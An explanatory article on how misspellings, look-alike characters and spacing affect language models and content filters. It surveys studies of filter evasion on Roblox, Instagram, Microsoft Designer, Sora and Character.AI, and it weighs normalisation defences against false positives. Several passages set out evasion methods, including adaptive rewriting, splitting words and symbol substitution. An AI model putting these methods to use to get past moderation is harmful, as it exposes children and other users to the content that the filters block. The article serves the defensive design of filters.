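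Added spaces can do even less harm. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside the words of 500 school maths problems, at 11 levels ranging from no added spaces to one between every pair of letters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores at every level. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash got worse at intermediate levels but recovered at higher ones.

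### Where reading breaks down

All of these models become less accurate as words are altered more, usually gradually. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, scrambling a quarter of a word's inner letters left the final vector almost identical to that of the original, but scrambling all of them reduced the similarity to about 0.5. Oddly, in the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the vectors for the most scrambled words moved towards the original in the earlier layers and away again in the later ones, as if the model had identified an unrelated word.

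The number of damaged words also matters. The four smaller models averaged 74% accuracy with correct spelling, but less than 40% when Zhu and colleagues raised the share of damaged words from 10% to 30%. They attribute the losses to two linked problems. The fragments of a damaged word carry the wrong content and draw attention away from the words that matter.

When the researchers gave four models damaged maths problems but substituted attention patterns from the undamaged versions, accuracy fell further in all four, though in one the drop could have been chance. Restoring both the attention patterns and the token vectors recovered 71% of the lost accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, 54% in Mistral and 45% in Gemma, with no clear gain in Qwen. Suppressing attention to the odd fragments lowered accuracy by up to 31 percentage points, so the models were evidently using those fragments to recover the intended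 meaning.

Models can sometimes read heavily altered text better than moderately altered text. Tong and colleagues also gave models two versions of a long document and asked which lines were missing from the second. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash did worst when a moderate share of the letters were separated by spaces, and partly recovered when all of them were. Grok 4.1 Fast got worse more or less steadily as spaces were added, and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout.

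The researchers suggest that the three models can process whole words or single letters, but have trouble with an irregular mixture of intact words and fragments. More regular spacing weakened the dip, which supports this explanation, but they couldn't examine the models' internal workings to confirm it. The task is also unusually strict. An answer counts only if it reproduces a missing line exactly, so a model could fail even if it can identify what the document is about.

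Extra characters make text harder for a model to read than extra token boundaries do. To try to stop students from copying exam questions into a chatbot, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every visible one in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. The table shows the share of maths problems that two models solved.

| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3 30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
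|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

With two invisible characters, Qwen3 30B solved 7.0% of the problems. The models differ greatly, so there is no single amount of noise at which they all stop being able to read the text. Longer texts were also harder to read. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and altered that too, Qwen3 30B's score with one invisible character fell from 57.5% to 22.3%.

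To separate the effect of the extra characters from that of the token boundaries, they then left the text unchanged but forced the tokenizer to treat every character as its own token. Qwen3 32B still solved 93.0% of the problems, compared with 95.6% normally. The smallest model in the family, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Larger models can read a word letter by letter with little loss of accuracy, but they have more difficulty identifying which characters to ignore.

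Visible clutter can be worse. Adding the letter "A" after every character reduced Qwen3 30B's accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokenizer often joined the added "A" to a neighbouring letter, hiding the original. The researchers confirmed this by forcing the tokenizer to keep each character separate, which returned accuracy to the level they expected.

When the larger Qwen model handled the noise successfully, it often began by writing out a clean copy of the problem in whole words or parts of words, even when it had received the input one letter at a time. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had recovered the meaning before it began to write, rather than mechanically deleting the noise.

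To evade a keyword filter, a user needs a string that the filter misses but the model can still read. Changing one character is often enough to get past a filter that looks for exact matches, because a capable model can usually still read the word, and can often read words with more changes. The model may still refuse the request, and a similar model used as a moderator may overlook the same word, but the keyword filter misses it in either case.

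Of the 4.2 million strings that look-alikes and separators allow for "badger", 33 contain only one change and 495 contain two. A model is most likely to read these 528 strings, and the exact match misses all of them. Most of the other strings are heavily altered, and many models might not recognise them.

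## What do people do when a filter blocks them?

Some people give up when a filter blocks them, and others complain or move to a service with looser rules. Many try again with different wording. The most detailed recent evidence about these retries comes from Roblox, an online platform where children and adults play games and chat by text.

### The Roblox audit

Kaushik and colleagues recorded public chat in four popular Roblox games (Adopt Me!, Berry Avenue, Brookhaven and Royale High) during 2024 and 2025. Roblox gives outsiders no direct access to its chat data, so the researchers filmed the chat window and transcribed the video with text-recognition software. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. To check the software, they transcribed two hours of video by hand and found that the software had recovered about 92% of the messages.

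Roblox replaces text it judges unacceptable with hash signs before the message appears. The paper counts 88,273 messages masked this way. Its figures for individual games add up to slightly different totals, with 88,723 masked messages out of 1,941,005. By either count, Roblox masked something in 4% to 5% of messages.

To learn how people respond to masking, the researchers selected users with at least seven masked messages. They included users from all four games and from groups with different rates of masking, so that a few very active users would not dominate. They read each person's chat history and stopped when they found no new techniques in further users' histories, after reading 12,612 messages from 94 users, or about 134 each.

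They found six patterns. The examples in the table are harmless equivalents, not messages from the study.

| Pattern | What the user does after a block | Example with "badger" |
|---|---|---|
| Division over lines | Sends the blocked word or sentence in pieces, one message after another | "bad", then "ger" |
| Rewording | Makes the same statement in another form or order | "Badgers are my favourite" after "I like badgers best" |
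| Altered spelling | Spells the word by sound, adds or drops letters, or inserts a space or full stop | "bajer" |
| Code word | Uses an abbreviation or a substitute that the context explains | "old stripy" |
| Symbol substitution, or "leet speak" | Replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols | "b4dger" |
| Probing | Tries one form after another to see which ones pass | "bdgr", then "it starts with bad" |

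Most often, users split text across several lines. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to the fact that chat users send short messages in sequence and can react each time the filter masks one. In one exchange, a user asked for the contact details of a player who seemed to be a child. After Roblox masked a message, the user sent the key word in two pieces.

Users reworded messages mainly to share personal information. One person was sending a series of digits, saw some of them masked and wrote the rest as words. Another gave a first name, which Roblox masked, and then made the same statement in a different word order, which left the name visible.

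People used altered spelling for both swearing and sexual terms. One user got a misspelled sexual term through, but the filter masked the next message. The user then succeeded with a more distorted version. All the code words the researchers saw were insults. A user probing the filter wanted to name an outside chat app, but Roblox masked the name. The user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking and finally got the name across by describing its spelling.

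Code words and rewording can leave every word correctly spelled, and in that case better spelling correction would not help.

### Why the audit gives no success rate

The researchers could see the chat only after Roblox had moderated it. When the filter blocked an altered spelling, the researchers saw a row of hash signs and could not tell what the user had typed. The transcripts therefore show only the altered spellings that passed. The paper could not have calculated a success rate for any technique from these recordings, because that also requires the number of failures.

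Even successful evasions are hard to count. Many Roblox players are children who misspell words by accident, as Kaushik and colleagues point out. The text-recognition software also gets some letters wrong, and those errors look just like deliberate misspellings.

The software could also have removed genuine retries. Because the same message appeared in many frames of video, the researchers deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to another. If a user resent a 40-character message with one letter changed, the two versions would be about 97% similar, and the software might have discarded one as a duplicate. The transcripts may therefore be missing some altered spellings that users typed, as well as including some that nobody typed.

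Another limit is that the audit covered only people with seven or more masked messages. This group is useful for finding persistent users' retry techniques, but it excludes anyone who stopped after one mask, so the audit can't show what share of blocked users retry.

The audit also does not test a keyword filter alone. Roblox sometimes masked whole phrases, which Kaushik and colleagues interpret as evidence that its filter uses AI to judge context. The masked first name supports this, because a simple blocklist containing the name would have masked it in both sentences, whatever the word order. A plain keyword filter might well do worse against the same users, but the researchers did not compare the two.

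These conversations were also between people, who may know the latest slang or remember a joke from an earlier game, so a chatbot might not understand some code words that work on Roblox. Misspellings are more likely to work on a chatbot, because capable language models can read many of them.

A separate part of the audit looked for harmful messages that Roblox had left visible. The researchers had a language model flag suspicious conversations and then read a sample themselves. They confirmed 39 of 80 conversations flagged for sexual content. They report that sexual content often appeared as partial words, broken spelling or innuendo, but do not say how much of it relied on spelling.

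### A block tells the user what failed

A filter that masks blocked words shows the sender which words it blocked. Someone who types "I saw a badger today" and sees "I saw a ###### today" knows that only "badger" needs to change. If the filter rejects the whole message instead, any of the five words could be responsible, but most people would guess the right one and could check by sending the sentence without it.

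Each further attempt gives users more information about what is blocked, so they can keep changing a message in response to the filter's decisions until a version passes. This is called adaptive rewriting. The Roblox users did it by hand, and a program can do it much faster.

Someone who learns from each block may need far fewer attempts than someone who guesses at random. Suppose again that a filter catches 90% of a word's readable variants, so a random guess has a 10% chance of passing. Suppose also that it catches every variant with added spaces or look-alike symbols but no misspellings. A person whose "bad ger" is blocked can guess that "badg er" will fail too and try a different kind of change. If they try one variant of each kind, they will succeed by the third attempt.

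Users can misread a filter's feedback, which makes it less useful. After the filter masked an entire message, one Roblox player disguised the word "name" with a symbol. A full mask doesn't show which word triggered the filter, so the player may have changed a word that was never a problem. The disguise would still have seemed to work, and the player might have used it again.

An operator could leave out the reason for a block. That would slow down deliberate evasion, but people whose innocent requests were blocked would not know what to change. Hiding the block altogether is difficult in a chatbot because the user is waiting for an answer and will notice if the reply doesn't address the question.

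Another option is to count failed attempts against the user. In the Roblox data, a small number of users sent most of the masked messages, and the system seemed to check each message without considering the sender's history. Kaushik and colleagues recommend a slower, more thorough check for anyone who exceeds a set number of masked messages. This could affect innocent people whose messages were repeatedly masked by mistake, but the extra check would not have to block anything by itself.

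### Altered hashtags on Instagram

Communities can also adapt to a blocklist over several years. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags used to promote eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had moved to altered spellings of the restricted tags. The 17 tags in the study had about 40 variants each on average. Posts with these variants received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags.

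The posts under the new spellings also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community did, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of the research. A later study of more than two million Instagram posts, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), found that spelling variation in this community became more frequent over time.

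These results are good evidence that the restrictions failed to remove the community. The title of the university's summary claims that banning words "makes it worse", but the evidence that the restrictions made the community more active is weaker. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been its most committed members, who would probably like and comment more under any tag.

On Instagram, a new spelling of a hashtag had to spread through the community, because a hashtag is useful only if other people search for it. A chatbot user just needs a spelling that one model can read, even if no one else uses it.

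The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and, when someone selected a tag, showing links to help organisations. This would give people less reason to invent new spellings, since the original would still work. Character.AI's under-18 version used its list of suicide and self-harm terms similarly. The approach is less suitable where the law requires a service to prevent the content itself.

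### Image and video generators

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on Twitter. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft Designer, which generates images from written descriptions. Users got around Microsoft's blocks by altering celebrities' names or describing sexual content indirectly, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*.

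Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating and that its rules prohibited such images. It also warned that people who repeatedly tried to make them could lose access. It then added protections to Designer. Users later complained that celebrities' names produced generic women, according to B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes*. These complaints suggest that the change had some effect, though they do not show how many altered names still worked.

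In this incident, a check missed an altered name, but the model behind it still matched it to the person. The same failure affects chatbots, although here the altered words were names rather than sexual terms, and the output was an image. The behaviour would fit a blocklist of names, but a classifier could have made the same mistake.

Users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, have discussed similar methods. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 videos. Some commenters had concluded that Sora checked prompts for keywords, and they recommended misspellings, extra spaces, emojis, other languages or indirect descriptions. Much of this advice was about copyrighted characters, not sexual content.

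One commenter claimed that a certain misspelling worked every time. Shen and colleagues did not test such claims, so the comments are better evidence of what users believed than of how Sora worked. Other commenters complained that Sora had blocked harmless requests without explanation, or had rejected something it had allowed the day before. Some objected to the misuse of real people's images, so not all of the commenters wanted weaker rules.

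Public advice like this saves other people from having to find a variant themselves. Operators can also use it to learn which variants to look for. Microsoft changed Designer within days of the press reports, but an operator can respond this quickly only if someone notices the advice and passes it on.

### Complaints and experiments on companion chatbots

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) come closest to the subject of sexual requests to chatbots in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a study of 2,078 Reddit posts from seven communities that Character.AI users visit. A small group of users disliked characters that turned conversations sexual uninvited, but complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Users said the filter could stop a reply halfway through or interrupt a story at its most dramatic point.

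Some of these users asked on Reddit for ways around the filter. Others described methods they had tested or posted their results, and received praise and questions. Kieserman and colleagues do not report how many attempts succeeded or how many involved spelling.

The researchers also confirmed that Character.AI used a basic keyword filter to stop people from entering slurs and swear words when they created characters. Even so, they found a character described as a paedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it to the company. This filter checked only the descriptions of characters, so its gaps do not show how well the company checked conversations.

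Even when a user gets an altered request through in a conversation, it is hard to know which of Character.AI's several checks failed. If a reply stops halfway, it probably triggered a check on the model's output, which may be spelled correctly no matter how the user wrote the request.

Users also have trouble telling a stricter filter from other changes, so if a spelling suddenly stops working, they may blame the filter for a change in the model. In Reddit posts examined in *Technically Love* (2026), people were dissatisfied when they thought a service had tightened its restrictions, and one asked whether the filter had become stronger that month. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* reports that many Character.AI users noticed a sudden change in their characters' personalities. The company denied making major changes but said some users might have encountered a test of smaller ones.

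Many complaints came from people who said they weren't looking for sexual content. One of them wrote on Reddit that the filter kept interfering with ordinary role-play, and used symbols to disguise the word "filter" in the post. Character.AI's filter had no effect on Reddit, so altering sensitive words may have become a habit.

Young users in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) likewise said that moderation blocked legitimate fantasy. A 13-year-old who enjoyed role-play with mafia bosses wanted to be able to punch them before a warning appeared. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), another Character.AI user tried to generate a violent scene to see how much the moderation would allow. People therefore test these filters for reasons other than sex, and some blocks that users call mistakes may correctly apply a rule they dislike.

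A determined adult may find it easier to switch services than to disguise the spelling of a request. 404 Media found that people frustrated with the restrictions on Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT often made their own chatbots on sites such as Chub AI, though these sites tended to require more technical skill. Chub AI told eSafety that it did not check prompts for pornography. Kieserman and colleagues warn that strict limits could push people towards less regulated services. An operator that saw fewer sexual requests after tightening its filter would not know whether users had lost interest or moved to another service.

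Reddit posts are also a poor guide to how common sexual requests are. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), sexual role-play was the main subject of less than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions. But some communities ban explicit material, and many people may not want to discuss their private sexual conversations publicly.

### The missing measurement

No public study appears to have measured how often altered spelling gets a chatbot to produce sexual text. An operator could calculate this from its own records if it kept both blocked and passed messages. For each altered request, it would need to know whether the filter let it through, whether the model interpreted it correctly, whether the model complied and whether the reply reached the user. A user who posts "it worked" on Reddit is reporting only one request that succeeded at all four steps.

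Independent researchers could instead test a filter and a model under their own control, but the result would depend heavily on which spellings they tried. Random typing errors could succeed much less often than the spellings people settle on after several blocks. A realistic test would therefore have to let participants see each block and try again.

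## Why not list every variant or correct the spelling first?

Nobody could list all 4.2 million variants of "badger", but a filter can normalise each message and compare the result with one standard spelling. Each step in a full pipeline recovers some altered spellings, but most steps also make some innocent text look like a blocklist entry.

The filter should make these changes to a copy of the user's text and pass the original to the model. Damaged formatting in the copy then does no harm unless it causes the filter to block a message wrongly.

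### Repairing the characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, has many versions of the same letter, such as circled letters and the full-width letters that people use beside Japanese text. If a user types "badger" in full-width letters, a filter that looks for exact matches will miss it. Unicode's compatibility forms replace these versions with the ordinary letter, and the Unicode Consortium suggests these forms for loose matching.

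Unicode's compatibility forms lose some information, such as when they turn "2⁵" into "25". According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), programs must not apply these forms blindly, because they can remove distinctions that affect the meaning. This is a minor risk for a filter that works on a copy of the text. The bigger limitation is that the forms leave unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation unchanged, so they don't help a filter catch "badgr", "b4dger" or "bad ger".

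They don't repair a "badger" with a Cyrillic "a" either, because Unicode treats that letter as a separate character and not as a version of the Latin one. The consortium has a table of look-alikes for this purpose in Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). For text that runs from left to right, a program reduces a string to a "skeleton" in four steps:

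1. Separate accented letters into a letter and an accent.
2. Delete certain invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group.
4. Repeat the first step.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. The filter must also compute a skeleton for each blocklist entry, because some ordinary characters change too, such as the digit "1", which becomes a lowercase "l".

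The table doesn't measure how similar two characters are, and the consortium acknowledges that the test may therefore match too much. Users who write in other scripts are the most at risk of false matches. The Russian word for litter, "сор", has the same skeleton as the English word "cop", so a filter with "cop" on its list would block it. In Persian, only an invisible character distinguishes a word meaning "names of" from one meaning "a letter", and the second step deletes that character.

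On an English-language service, an operator could instead flag any word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, since few people have an innocent reason to write one. That rule would miss a word written entirely in Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

The order of the steps matters because the look-alike table and the compatibility forms convert some characters differently. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo reports that they differ on 31 of the table's roughly 6,565 characters. The long "s" of old books, for instance, becomes "s" under the compatibility forms but "f" in the table, which goes by shape. According to the same article, the table is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for normalising text. The skeleton it produces is useful for comparison but may no longer be readable.

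### Replacing symbols and joining letters

A filter needs a separate table to convert substitutions such as "4" for "a". *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic game chat. The system converts "1" to "i", "3" to "e", "4" to "a", "5" to "s" and "7" to "t", so "b4dg3r" becomes "badger".

This table turns "1" into "i", but the Unicode table turns it into "l". Either can be right, since "b1rd" means "bird" and "1ion" means "lion". If the look-alike step runs first, it changes "b1rd" to "blrd" and the filter misses the word. The filter could check both readings, but each "1" in a message doubles the number of strings to compare. This table also changes digits that are meant as numbers, so "747" becomes "tat".

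Separated letters are harder to handle. The simplest rule is to delete all spaces and punctuation, which recovers "badger" from "bad ger" and "b.a.d.g.e.r" but also joins unrelated words. "Bad German" then contains "badger", and so does "Please have your badge ready". Whole-word matching can't prevent these errors, because the message no longer has any word boundaries.

A more careful rule joins only runs of single letters, such as "b a d g e r". It would rarely affect ordinary sentences, but it recovers far fewer disguised words. Of the 1,023 separated forms of "badger", only 243 (24%) have a separator in every gap between letters, so the rule misses the other 780, including "bad ger".

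Some pipelines also shorten repeated letters. A rule that reduces each run to one letter corrects "baaadger" to "badger", but it also changes "good" to "god".

### Correcting and approximating misspellings

None of these steps corrects "badgr". A spelling corrector can, but "badgr" is one edit from both "badger" and "badge", so the corrector has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

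Spelling correctors often make mistakes with names. A corrector without "Bader" in its dictionary could change the name of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg to Ruth Badger Ginsburg. Correction can also hide a real violation. If a forbidden slang word is missing from the dictionary, the corrector may replace it with an acceptable word before the filter checks the text. The filter should therefore check both the original and the corrected text.

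Approximate matching leaves the text alone and relaxes the comparison. The filter calculates the edit distance, which is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the entry into the word in the message, and blocks the word if the distance is within a set limit. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of the entry and the first *j* letters of the word. Then:

D(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of
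- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, for a deletion
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, for an insertion
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the two letters are equal and 1 if one replaces the other

The table applies this to "badger" and "badgr". The top row and left column count the edits from or to an empty string. Every other cell depends on the cells above it, to its left, and diagonally up and to the left.

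| | (empty) | b | a | d | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| r | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell shows the answer, which is one edit. This formula counts a swap of two adjacent letters, as in "bagder", as two edits, so some programs add a rule that counts it as one.

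With that rule and a limit of one edit, the filter catches all 337 single-edit variants of "badger", including those nobody has thought of. But some of those variants are other words, so the filter also blocks "badge", "badges", "banger" and "bagger". With a limit of two edits, it also blocks "danger", "larger", "anger", "budget" and "burger", which would make it useless for most conversations.

Allowing one edit causes more false matches for short entries, because one edit changes more of the word. "Cat" is one edit from "at", "can", "car" and "cut". An operator could allow edits only in longer entries, but many swear words have just four letters, and the filter would match those only if they were spelled exactly as listed.

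Combining the steps produces more errors. Suppose a filter deletes spaces and then looks for any stretch of text within one edit of "badger". "Badge" is one deletion away, so the filter blocks every message in which a word starting with "ge" directly follows "bad", such as "bad genes", "bad gear" or "bad general".

### An early test of repairing words first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured how much correcting the spelling first can help. They used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A simulated attacker then tried changing single letters inside words until one change reversed the classification. For a two-letter attack, it kept the most damaging change and tried adding another.

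As a defence, the researchers put a word recogniser in front of BERT, a small neural network trained to restore misspelled words from their letters and the surrounding sentence. When the recogniser didn't recognise a word, it could pass the word on unchanged or replace it with a neutral word such as "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy with each defence.

| Defence | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
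|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Extra training on altered reviews that had fooled BERT | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Free spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best defence recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost in both attacks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two percentage points. An attacker who changed a single letter still reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 75%.

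The most accurate recogniser, which passed unknown words to a second, larger recogniser, got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that replaced them with the neutral word "a". But BERT's accuracy under a one-letter attack was slightly lower with the more accurate recogniser, at 73%. Pruthi and colleagues explain that an attacker benefits from having many different outputs to try. If all unknown strings become "a", most changes lead to the same result.

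Replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word would not work in a keyword filter. If the recogniser replaced "badgr" with "a", the filter would find nothing to block, and the model would still receive the original request. In a second test, where BERT predicted whether two sentences meant the same, the replacement lowered accuracy from 89% to 84% even without any attack, because the recogniser had changed correctly spelled names.

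### Newer tests of normalisation

The closest recent test to a chatbot filter comes from *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), which presents a classifier for Polish text that covers sexual content, hate, vulgarity, crime and self-harm. Górski and colleagues altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's decisions changed. They then added a program that replaces look-alikes and symbols, repairs spacing and shortens repeated letters, but leaves numbers and web addresses unchanged.

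| Alteration | Decisions changed without normalisation | Decisions changed with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Normalisation repaired most of the damage from single alterations, though the program deliberately did not restore missing accents. Normalisation helped much less with the heavy combination, possibly because one alteration can prevent a repair step from recognising another.

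These results are probably too favourable. Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop", because their program reversed alterations they had generated themselves, and the classifier had seen some of the same kinds in training. Real users could alter their words in other ways. All the test prompts were harmful, so the experiment didn't measure how often normalisation would make the classifier block an innocent message.

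In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on a different problem, detecting AI-written text. Their program replaced look-alike characters, removed accents and invisible characters, and tidied spacing. It helped with only two of the twelve kinds of alteration. Detection rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for look-alikes and from 1.12% to 96.98% for invisible spaces. The limited gain is to be expected, since the program has no step for correcting spelling or recognising a paraphrase.

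The same researchers found that operators who train their own classifier can lose useful examples if they normalise the training texts first. Many altered texts became identical to the originals, so the usual removal of duplicates deleted them. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223 and left the classifier with fewer altered texts to learn from. The best results came from training on unnormalised text and normalising only when checking.

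Other languages need different steps. For Chinese, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* proposes converting text to its pronunciation in Latin letters, which would reveal substitutes that sound like a forbidden word. It also proposes a table for expanding abbreviations, which made up 6.58% of the toxic passages from Weibo. The paper does not test either step.

A language model could restore the spelling instead. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* tested models on turning altered toxic text into clearly spelled, neutral text. They did very poorly without examples. With five examples, they often restored the spelling but left the toxic meaning in place. That output failed the task, but it is what a filter needs. Training on the paper's data gave the best results, so an operator would probably have to collect altered messages to train a model on first.

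### What looser matching costs

Whether a looser filter is worth using depends on how many messages break the rules. In an invented example, a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 7,000 ask for badgers in plain spelling, 3,000 ask for them in altered spelling, and 990,000 are acceptable. An exact filter catches 95% of the plain requests and 2% of the altered ones, and wrongly blocks 0.1% of acceptable messages. A looser filter also catches 95% of the plain requests and raises the share of altered ones caught to 70%, but it wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable messages.

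| | Exact filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Altered requests caught | 60 | 2,100 |
| Share of all badger requests caught | 67% | 87.5% |
| Acceptable messages blocked | 990 | 9,900 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 87% | 47% |

Because acceptable messages outnumber requests for badgers by 99 to 1, even a 1% false positive rate blocks many acceptable messages. The looser filter catches 2,040 more requests but blocks 8,910 more acceptable messages, or more than four for each extra request caught. To keep 87% of its blocks correct, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.13%.

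This gets worse as violations become rarer. The next table keeps the same rates, with 30% of the requests in altered spelling, and changes only the number of badger requests.

| Badger requests per million messages | Exact filter: blocks that are right | Looser filter: blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 91% |

A filter that matches words more loosely could therefore suit a service where users constantly test the rules but be a poor choice for a homework helper. For the same reason, testing any filter on mostly harmful messages will make it look more precise than it would be in use.

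Real systems show a similar spread. Górski and colleagues cite results from Polish user traffic in which only a few per cent of messages were harmful. In that traffic, 77.7% of alerts from the classifier Bielik Guard were correct, compared with 31.6% and 11.4% for two competitors. The figures come from Bielik Guard's own developers and concern classifiers, not keyword filters, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

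Error counts don't measure how bad each error is. An operator may accept four blocked bedtime stories to stop one sexual conversation with a child, but would be less willing to if the service had reliable age checks. Users whose messages the filter blocks by mistake may disagree.

### Who bears the errors

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. Residents of Penistone and Clitheroe have had similar trouble. Programmers still call this mistake the Scunthorpe problem. It happens when a filter looks for banned strings of letters inside longer words.

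Looser matching also blocks harmless text. In 2004, London's Horniman Museum failed to receive some of its email because filters treated its name as a disguised sexual phrase. In 2008, the free wireless service in the New Zealand town of Whakatāne blocked searches for the town's name because its filter compared words by sound, and the Māori "wh" usually sounds like an "f".

Hotmail rejected a Scottish man's surname in 2004 because it contained a slang word. The company first told him to get past the filter by writing a zero in place of the "o", and later allowed the name. A filter that changed zeros to letters before checking would have rejected that spelling too.

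An operator can fix errors like these with an allowlist, a list of acceptable words that the filter ignores, as Whakatāne did. For "badger", the allowlist would contain "badge", "badges" and "banger". But a user could then write about "the striped badge that lives in a sett", and the model might well work out which animal they meant.

An allowlist doesn't help when someone has a good reason to use a blocked word. A person who asks a chatbot about contraception, a sexually transmitted infection or coming out may need the same words as a person who asks for erotica. Normalisation extends this wrongful blocking to people who misspell the words, such as a teenager whose question about an infection might have passed an exact filter.

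There are recorded cases of such errors in health, sexuality and law:

- In 2003, a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Parliament was debating at the time.
- In 2010, Microsoft suspended an Xbox Live player for writing that he lived in Fort Gay, a real town in West Virginia.
- In 2024, Facebook restricted pages with the abbreviation "CP", which can stand for child pornography. CP Teens UK, a charity concerned with cerebral palsy, lost its page for a year.

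The Reddit rule against transgender topics that removed "entrenched" is another example, although it would have harmed people even if it had matched only its intended targets. These incidents show that the same groups can face both deliberate and accidental blocking. They don't show how often such blocking happens, because nobody counted the messages that passed, and none of the cases involved a chatbot.

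### How far to take it

Messages are still worth normalising. Replacing look-alike characters and removing invisible ones takes almost no computing time, and Mady and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible. These steps also undo changes that a user can make without making the text harder for a person to read. On an English-language service, they should affect few innocent messages.

Normalisation might even prevent some false positives when a classifier or a language model does the checking. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), altering the shapes of Chinese characters raised the moderators' miss rate for harmful text by 6.1 percentage points and their false positive rate by 4.7 points. Restoring the characters could reduce both, though the benchmark's figures don't show whether it would.

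A moderate pipeline might apply the compatibility forms, map look-alike characters and join single letters. Suppose it catches 40% of altered requests and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. In the million-message example, it would catch 1,140 more requests than the exact filter and wrongly block 198 more messages, and 87% of its blocks would still be correct. These rates are also invented, and an operator would have to measure its own on ordinary traffic, one step at a time.

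Deleting all spaces, correcting spelling and matching within one edit are too error-prone to justify a block on their own, but they can select messages for a slower check of the whole sentence. In the example, the looser filter would select 18,650 messages, less than 2% of the total, and the slower check could then let through the 9,900 acceptable ones among them.

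## Do trained classifiers and language-model moderators close the gap?

The slower check could be a trained classifier or a language-model moderator, which is a general language model instructed to judge whether a text breaks a rule. Either may recognise "badgr" even if nobody has listed that spelling. Both still miss a lot of disguised text, especially when someone keeps rewriting it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on messages that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms. On average, the models missed 38.4% of the original messages. After a program rewrote the messages over 12 rounds, 80.3% passed with their harmful meaning still recognisable.

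### Words, word pieces and characters

How badly an altered spelling affects a classifier depends partly on the units the classifier reads.

A classifier that reads whole words has a fixed vocabulary and typically replaces every string outside it with the same "unknown word" entry, so it treats "badgr" and "xqzvt" identically. It can catch a misspelled request only if the other words in the sentence reveal the topic, as in "Tell me about the badgr and its sett".

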